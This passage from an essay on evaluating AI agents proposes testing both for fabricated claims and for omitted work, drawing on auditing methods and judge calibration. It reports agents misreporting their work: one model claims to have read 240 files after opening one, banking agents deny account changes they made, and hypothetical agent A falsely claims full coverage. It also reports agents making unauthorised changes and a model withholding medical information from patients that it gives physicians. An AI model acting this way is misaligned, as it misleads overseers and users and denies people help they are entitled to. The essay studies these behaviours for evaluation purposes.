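However, 18 of the 125 GPT-5.2 answers were empty, and each received the maximum omission score. In the main run, 85 of its 86 empty answers had hit the output length limit, so they may reflect a technical setting more than caution. Without the empty answers, GPT-5.2's omission score falls to 0.64, the lowest of the six models. It then ranks first on both scores and Claude Opus second, while DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini almost tie on omissions.

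Comparing answers to patients and physicians provides better evidence that models withhold information they have. Gringras wrote each of 22 scenarios as both a patient's question and a physician's. In the alprazolam scenario, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded answers but gave the psychiatrist one in all five.

Five models scored an average of 0.38 points worse on omissions when answering patients. This average excludes GPT-5.2 because of its empty answers. The paired questions differ in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap. For Claude Opus, the gap was 0.65 when it graded its own answers but only 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash, the benchmark's primary judge, graded a larger set.

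In the paper, the primary judge found no omission harm in 477 (86.6%) of the 551 answers in which the structured evaluation found some. Two physicians who graded 100 answers with the judge's rubric largely agreed with the judge, so this gap may not mean that LLM judges can't detect omissions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the physicians' agreement with the judge was 0.571 and 0.745, compared with 0.578 between the two physicians.

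The judge's rubric probably explains much of the discrepancy. It caps an answer's omission score at 1 if the answer offers at least one concrete step that the user can take. An answer that withholds the schedule but sends the patient to an emergency department can meet this condition. The structured evaluation instead checks the answer against the whole list of critical actions and penalises each missing one.

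The 86.6% therefore mainly shows that two ways of defining an omission can give very different results. It doesn't establish which grader was right, because only seven of the physician-graded answers also had a structured score. The scenarios are also unsuitable for estimating how often models omit things in ordinary use, since Gringras chose ones that triggered caution in at least four models.

### Do the medical results carry over to agents?

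The medical studies are most relevant to the report check because a clinical note, like an agent's report, should record what mattered in a longer series of events. The studies' methods carry over well, including weighting errors by severity and comparing a model with one that does nothing.

The percentages apply less well to agents, whose mix of errors can be quite different. In the MExAS searches, GPT-6.1-Sol missed slightly more documents than it wrongly included, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly included about three times as many as it missed, although faulty labels may account for some of these.

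How much harm an error does also depends on the task. A patient may never learn that a model failed to recommend a test, but a supplier will usually ask about an unpaid invoice. A payment to a fraudster, though, may be impossible to recover. There is also less reason for a model to withhold help when paying invoices than when answering a question about sedatives.

Reiter knows of no studies outside medicine that found omissions to be a bigger problem than hallucinations. A company working with one of his students on a legal task considers omissions its biggest problem, but that is only one company's view.

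### Which errors agent benchmarks look for

In the task check, evaluators are more likely to notice missing work than extra actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that benchmarks often count a run as successful if the agent completes the request, even if it also makes unauthorised changes. The paper introduces SABench, which lists the authorised changes for each task, counts any other change as collateral damage, and reports how often such damage occurs in successful runs.

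Benchmarks may also fail to distinguish a harmful action from a harmless failure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for problems. They point out that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while failing the task. Leaking the details does far more harm, so this scoring penalizes omissions too heavily relative to unrequested actions.

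The logs contained several costly errors on τ-bench's airline tasks. In one, the agent refunded $200 instead of $100, and in another it charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Most of the eight published examples are mismeasurements, in which the agent did roughly what the customer wanted but used the wrong amount, card or cabin class. The researchers later excluded this agent because its prompt contained some of the benchmark's own tasks, so the examples do not show how common such errors are.

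*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that, like τ-bench, compares the entire final state with the expected one. This comparison detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated records, as well as missing or wrong results. But the grader needs access to the real final state. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* reports that in one kind of task in the medical benchmark MedAgentBench, the agent is told that it has changed a patient's record when no record has changed. The grader scores the agent's message, so it can't show whether anything in the record is missing or extra.

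A strict comparison also risks rejecting good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found eight valid solutions that the graders of OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, had rejected because the agent took a different route. Designers may therefore hesitate to treat every unexpected change as an error.

The table shows which errors a range of evaluations can detect. These evaluations are not a random sample, and several were designed to study omissions or unrequested actions.

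| Evaluation | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| **Task check** | | |
| τ³-Bench, airline tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Thinkingbox | Yes | Yes |
| SABench | Yes | Yes, reported separately |
| AppWorld | Yes | If a test covers them |
| SWE-bench Verified | If a test covers them | Only if they break a test |
| DeepSearchQA | Yes | Yes, reported separately |
| **Report check** | | |
| FActScore | No | Yes |
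| Advani's comparison of closing claims | No | False claims of success |
| The study of deception under conflicting incentives | No, by instruction | Yes |
| ToolFailBench | Mixed with other errors | Only after a tool call |
| Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks | Unreported failures | Fake files |
| OverclaimBench | Unreported gaps and missed defects | False claims of full coverage |

In the task check, all six evaluations test for missing work, but AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified have weaker coverage of unrequested actions. Neither these designs nor the leaderboard's findings suggest that omissions are under-tested here. Unrequested actions are probably under-tested, especially where they could do serious harm.

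The pattern reverses in the report check. All six evaluations test for some kind of false claim, but three do not test for omissions, and ToolFailBench groups them with other errors. Yet omissions can mislead users as badly as false claims. In OverclaimBench, about a third of the misleading reports made no false claim of full coverage but did not mention the unread files. Omissions are therefore probably under-tested in the report check, although no study here measures both their share of tests and their share of harm.

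Evaluators can also leave omissions untested when they check their own tools. Kapoor and colleagues had people review samples of the problems their log-search tool flagged, and 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. They did not measure how many problems the tool missed, because finding those in long transcripts would have been much harder.

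## How would testing in both directions change an agent benchmark?

A benchmark that tested in both directions would check the agent's report against the evidence, check the evidence against the report, and publish a separate rate for each kind of error. Users could then choose between agents according to which errors would harm them most. Researchers have tried most of the parts separately, but apparently nobody has combined them in one agent benchmark.

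### The protocol

The same six steps work for the task check and the report check:

1. Name the record, the source and whoever wrote the source. If the agent wrote the source or could have changed it, find another one for tracing.
2. Vouch a random sample of items from the record to get the fabrication rate.
3. Trace a random sample of items from the independent source to get the omission rate.
4. For the items that match, work out the amount or severity again without looking at the agent's value, then compare the two. The share that disagree is the mismeasurement rate.
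5. Publish the three rates with confidence intervals. Estimate the number of errors of each kind and multiply it by what one such error costs the user.
6. Score separately whether the agent disclosed the gaps in its work.

### A code review, step by step

In a hypothetical benchmark, an agent reviewing the code of a payments service must read all 1,200 files and list every defect it finds, with a severity for each. Agent A reports 300 defects.

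The evaluator can vouch these findings against the code. For tracing, she needs a list of real defects that doesn't come from the agent. She can give the agent an old copy of the code and use the 200 defects in it that the maintainers have since fixed, recording a severity for each. The agent must not have access to the fixes. Recent fixes are better because they are less likely to be in the model's training data, which would give it an unfair advantage.

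An engineer tries to reproduce a random 60 of the 300 findings. She confirms 51 and finds no basis for nine, so the fabrication rate is 15%. The evaluator then takes 80 of the maintainers' 200 defects and checks whether each is in the report. The report contains 56 and lacks 24, so the omission rate is 30%. Among the 56 matches, the agent's severity rating differs from the maintainers' in 14 cases (25%), and is too low in 11 and too high in three.

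At these rates, there would be about 45 fabrications and 60 omissions across the full lists. About 140 of the maintainers' defects would be in the report, 35 of them with the wrong severity.

The maintainers' list would be a poor source for vouching because it includes only about 140 of the agent's 300 findings. A grader that treated it as a complete answer key would count the other 160 or so as fabrications. Checking those against the code shows that only about 45 have no basis, while the remaining 115 or so are real defects that nobody had fixed yet.

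The table adds a more cautious agent B and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It also estimates lost developer time, assuming one hour for each false finding or wrong severity and five hours for each missed defect.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects reported | 300 | 120 |
| Fabrication rate | 9/60 = 15% (8–26%) | 3/60 = 5% (2–14%) |
| Omission rate | 24/80 = 30% (21–41%) | 44/80 = 55% (44–65%) |
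| Wrong severity | 14/56 = 25% (16–38%) | 4/36 = 11% (4–25%) |
| Estimated fabrications, omissions and wrong severities | 45, 60 and 35 | 6, 110 and 10 |
| Estimated cost | 380 hours | 566 hours |
| Files never opened | 180 | 500 |
| What the report says about them | Claims that the agent read all 1,200 files | Names all 500 |

Agent B clearly misses more defects. It probably invents fewer, but samples of 60 are too small to be sure. Given the hours lost to each kind of error, A is the better choice. If each missed defect loses w hours, A's errors lose 80 + 60w hours and B's lose 16 + 110w, so B is better when w is below about 1.3. An F1 score from the same rates would rank A first (0.77 against 0.61) however many hours each error loses.

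The test environment logs which files the agent opens. Without that log, the evaluator would have to take A's word that it read everything. In one run described in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

Disclosure needs its own score because a user of B knows that 500 files still need a review, but a user of A has no reason to check the 180 that A skipped. The evaluator can also test disclosure in both directions by calculating the share of unopened files that the report lists as unopened and the share of files listed as unopened that the agent did not open.

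### Database tasks already supply the counts

For tasks that end in a database, an evaluator can get all three counts from the comparison that τ-bench and similar benchmarks already make. She only has to match the rows of the expected and actual databases by a key, such as the invoice number:

- extra rows: keys in the actual database but not in the expected one (fabrications)
- missing rows: keys in the expected database but not in the actual one (omissions)
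- changed rows: keys in both, with different values (mismeasurements)

In the March example, this gives one extra payment, two missing payments and one changed amount. The key used to match payments has to come from the task. If the evaluator matches by a new random number that the software gives each payment, every payment will look both extra and missing.

Testing in both directions takes little extra computation. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar, uses standard database queries to list every row that the agent inserted, deleted or updated. It then compares these changes with the ones the task called for, because a deleted row is an error only if the task didn't require the deletion.

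The comparison has to cover the whole database. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models produced 20 damaging runs on one task about a change request. The benchmark's own check passed 18 of them because it covered only the request's status, but the agents had altered other fields, such as the description or the closing notes.

The evaluator also has to take her copy of the database after the agent finishes but before a scoring program changes it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring program that resets the database, replays the reference solution and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect its own score, because the program saves the agent's result first. But another program that scores the run afterwards will check the reference solution instead of the agent's work. In the researchers' test, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye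 passed this way.

A strict comparison can wrongly penalise changes that the task requires. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) reduced this risk by marking every fiftieth production record as protected and identifying it by a fingerprint of its original fields. Adding a field that the task required therefore left the fingerprint unchanged.

But comparing rows can't show what the user wanted. In 215 of the 392 trials where protected records were permanently lost, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. In one task, the agent was instructed to remove everything not on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. Whoever writes the expected state has to decide whether deleting the backup is an error.

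Kaya and colleagues also ran a report check, comparing the agents' reports with the measured damage. In at least a fifth of the trials where agents did damage, they gave no usable report of it, usually because they had run out of turns. Of the reports they completed, at least 4% overlooked or denied the change. The models were small, so larger ones may do better.

### Choosing the direction by incentive

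An evaluator with a limited budget can spend more of it testing in the direction where she expects errors. If training rewards an agent for appearing to succeed, its reports will probably overstate successes and understate problems, much as a company might overstate its assets and understate its liabilities. She should mainly vouch claims of success, such as tests passed and files read, against the log, and mainly trace failures and skipped steps from the log to the report.

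Suppose an evaluator has time for 100 checks on a coding agent's report. She might check 40 claims that a test passed against the log, and check whether 40 failed commands in the log appear in the report. The other 20 checks could look for the opposite errors, such as a reported failure that never happened or a completed change that the agent didn't mention. Auditors can test each account in one direction because double-entry bookkeeping links an error in one account to an error in another. An agent's report has no such link, so she can't drop these 20 checks. The banking agents that changed customers' accounts and then denied it show that such errors do occur.

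The direction of testing depends on what the training or the benchmark rewards. If an agent earns credit for each defect it reports, it may overstate problems, so each reported defect will need vouching, or checking against the underlying evidence.

Audit research gives this approach some support. *Does auditing reduce bias in financial reporting?* (Kinney and Martin, 1994) combined nine datasets from more than 1,500 audits. The auditors' corrections overwhelmingly lowered earnings and net assets, so the companies' draft accounts had mostly been too favourable. The total correction averaged two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as material.

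Individual accounts show a similar pattern. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) cites several studies in which sales and receivables were mostly overstated, and others in which payables and the cost of goods sold were mostly understated. All four errors make a company look healthier. Inventory fits the pattern less well, since three studies found no consistent direction and one found mostly overstatements. Chinese companies operating in Hong Kong mostly overstated payables because their systems couldn't handle prepayments, which shows that errors can be mostly in one direction without any motive.

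This evidence has a serious weakness because it covers only the errors auditors found. Auditors who search assets for overstatement will mostly find overstatements. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) warns that undiscovered misstatements may have different characteristics, and cites Eilifsen and Messier's 2000 review as the detailed account of this research.

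Caster and colleagues describe five experiments that show how this can happen. Researchers planted equal numbers of overstatements and understatements in customers' balances, then asked the customers to confirm what they owed. Customers were more likely to report the errors that overstated their debts. In one experiment, they reported only 47% of the planted errors. So receivables may look overstated partly because customers complain when a bill is too high. Customers' replies can't easily explain why earnings as a whole were too high, but a general habit of testing for overstatement might.

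An evaluator of agents can avoid the auditors' problem by planting errors in both directions and measuring how often she catches each kind. She can't tell whether an agent's errors mostly go in one direction without those rates.

### Calibrating the checker

Any checker, whether a person or an LLM judge, will miss some errors and flag some correct work. To measure both rates, the evaluator starts with reports that she has verified. She plants one error in some copies, leaves others unchanged, and gives them all to the checker in random order. In the code review, she could plant errors like these:

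- Fabrication: add a defect in a function that works correctly.
- Omission: delete a real finding and every other mention of it.
- Mismeasurement: change a finding's severity or assign it to the wrong file.

The detection rate is the share of altered reports that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered reports that it flags. Each type of error needs its own detection rate, since a checker that is good at catching fabrications may still miss most omissions.

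For database tasks, she could borrow the scripts Kaya and colleagues wrote for 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or updating too many rows. They used the scripts to compare database engines, but she could also use them to test whether a grader detects the damage.

Planted errors can also expose a fault in how the parts of the evaluation software are connected. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food orders. The agent's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but these notes could not make a conversation fail because the gate responded only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks. Planting a few errors in customers' carts would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

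### From a flag rate to an error rate

Once the evaluator knows a checker's detection and false-alarm rates, she can estimate how many outputs really contain an error. If p is the true share, the checker correctly flags some of the outputs with an error and wrongly flags some of the rest:

flag rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Solving for p gives:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

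Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the estimator in this form and notes that it assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

Fox and colleagues' pipeline for clinical notes flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of clean ones. If a checker with these rates flags 10% of an agent's outputs, the true omission rate is (10 − 2.7)/(24.6 − 2.7), or about 33%. In 1,000 outputs, about 333 would have an omission. The checker would flag 82 of these and 18 of the other 667, or 100 in total.

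The correction can also lower a rate. Suppose an LLM judge checks all 300 of agent A's findings and flags 62 (21%) as fabrications. If it catches 80% of planted fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of real findings, the corrected rate is about 15%.

The 33% estimate is uncertain partly because the calibration rates behind it are uncertain. Fox and colleagues measured those rates on 293 notes with an omission and 112 clean ones. With samples of that size and 1,000 outputs to judge, the 95% interval around the estimate runs from roughly 19% to 48%.

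A better mix of clean items and items with omissions would narrow the interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes adjusting the mix as calibration results come in. With the pipeline's rates, if 10% of outputs really had an omission, the best calibration set would be about three quarters clean, because most of the uncertainty would come from false alarms. If a third of outputs had one, the best set would be about 43% clean.

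### When the correction fails

The formula divides by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when this difference is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. With the pipeline's rates, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by about 4.6 points. One of the ordinary clinical judges flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. For that judge, a flag rate of 7% implies a true rate of 28%, 8% implies 83%, and 10% implies 194%, which is impossible.

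If the checker flags nothing, as happened with the food-ordering agent's gate, the formula gives an error rate of zero or less however many errors exist. Zhang, Wang and Lei also calculated that a 10% flag rate would have implied a true error rate of 29–56% at a detection rate of 18–22%. They call this only an illustration because they assumed the false-alarm rate and measured detection by recurring problem instead of by conversation.

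A mismatch between planted and natural errors can distort the estimated rate even more. The pipeline flagged 22.4% of the real clinical notes in which an earlier review had found nothing. If none of those notes had an omission, the true rate would be zero, but the formula would give 90% with the planted rates. Some of the notes may have had omissions, which would make the gap smaller, but the planted rates are clearly unsafe to use on real notes.

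The judge's rates may also differ between agents. If agent A writes long reports and agent B short ones, the judge may miss more errors in A's, and using the same calibration for both would then distort the comparison. An evaluator can protect against both problems by having people check a random sample of each agent's real outputs, including some that the judge did not flag. If the judge's rates on this sample differ much from its rates on planted errors, the evaluator should use the rates from the sample.

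The correction works much better with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge, GPT-5.4, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted three of 94 dissimilar pairs. With those rates, a one-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by only about 1.2 points. The study lists as a limitation its assumption that the judge's rates are the same for all 65,704 pairs.

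### What researchers have tried so far

| Part of the protocol | Already tried | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts from a database | *Agent-Diff* lists inserted, deleted and updated rows | Leaderboards with all three error rates |
| An independent log and a separate disclosure score | *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Testing disclosures in both directions |
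| The agent's report against measured changes | Kaya and colleagues | Doing this routinely in general agent benchmarks |
| Harm weights | Theodoro and Theodoro's prices for false and missed findings | Showing the cost at which the ranking of two agents reverses |
| Correction for the judge's errors | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Separate corrections for fabrications, omissions and mismeasurements by agents |
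| Direction by incentive | Auditors, on company accounts | Using it to divide an agent evaluator's samples |

### Objections

An omission rate may measure only the evaluator's taste, because people disagree about what belongs in a report. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models' agreement was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66, although the graders and the items were also different. An evaluator can therefore reduce the disagreement by writing the rubric before she sees any reports.

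She can also restrict tracing to things that almost any user would want to know, such as failed tests, unopened files and deleted data. The omission rate then covers only those things, but it means the same for every agent. A broader list can lead to false alarms. When the researchers made the pipeline flag missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59.0% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 35.7% of the clean ones.

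A more practical objection is that testing in both directions takes time and money. If reproducing a finding takes half an hour and looking up a known defect takes six minutes, checking agent A takes 38 hours of human work, and halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as long. An LLM judge is much cheaper but needs calibration. A benchmark can at least reuse its lists. About 90% of the clinical pipeline's $0.45 per note went on listing and grading the facts in the consultation, which has to be done only once. Spreading this cost over several versions of each note reduced the total to $0.14 per note. A benchmark that gives the same task to 50 agents would save even more.

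Publishing the rates also gives developers new targets. If a leaderboard rewards recall, an agent can pad its report with every defect it can imagine. Vouching catches the padding, but the harm weights determine how much padding is worthwhile. If a missed defect wastes five hours and a false finding wastes one, reporting a doubtful defect reduces the expected time lost when the defect has more than a one in six chance of being real. If users get more speculative findings than they want, the weights are wrong.

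An agent can score well on precision by omitting findings, as agent B partly does. Tracing exposes the missing findings, and B earns disclosure credit for naming the files it didn't open. The evaluator should give that credit only when a report identifies the gap precisely enough for someone to fill it, so a standard warning that "this review may be incomplete" shouldn't count.

Benchmark designers can keep a single ranking, which they may be most reluctant to lose, by combining the three rates using stated harm weights. If one agent is better on all three rates for the same task, any sensible weights will put it first. Otherwise, the designers can publish the point at which the order changes, such as the 1.3 hours per missed defect in the code review. A bank that expects a missed defect to cause days of work would choose agent A, while a team that plans to review all the code again might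 prefer B's shorter list.
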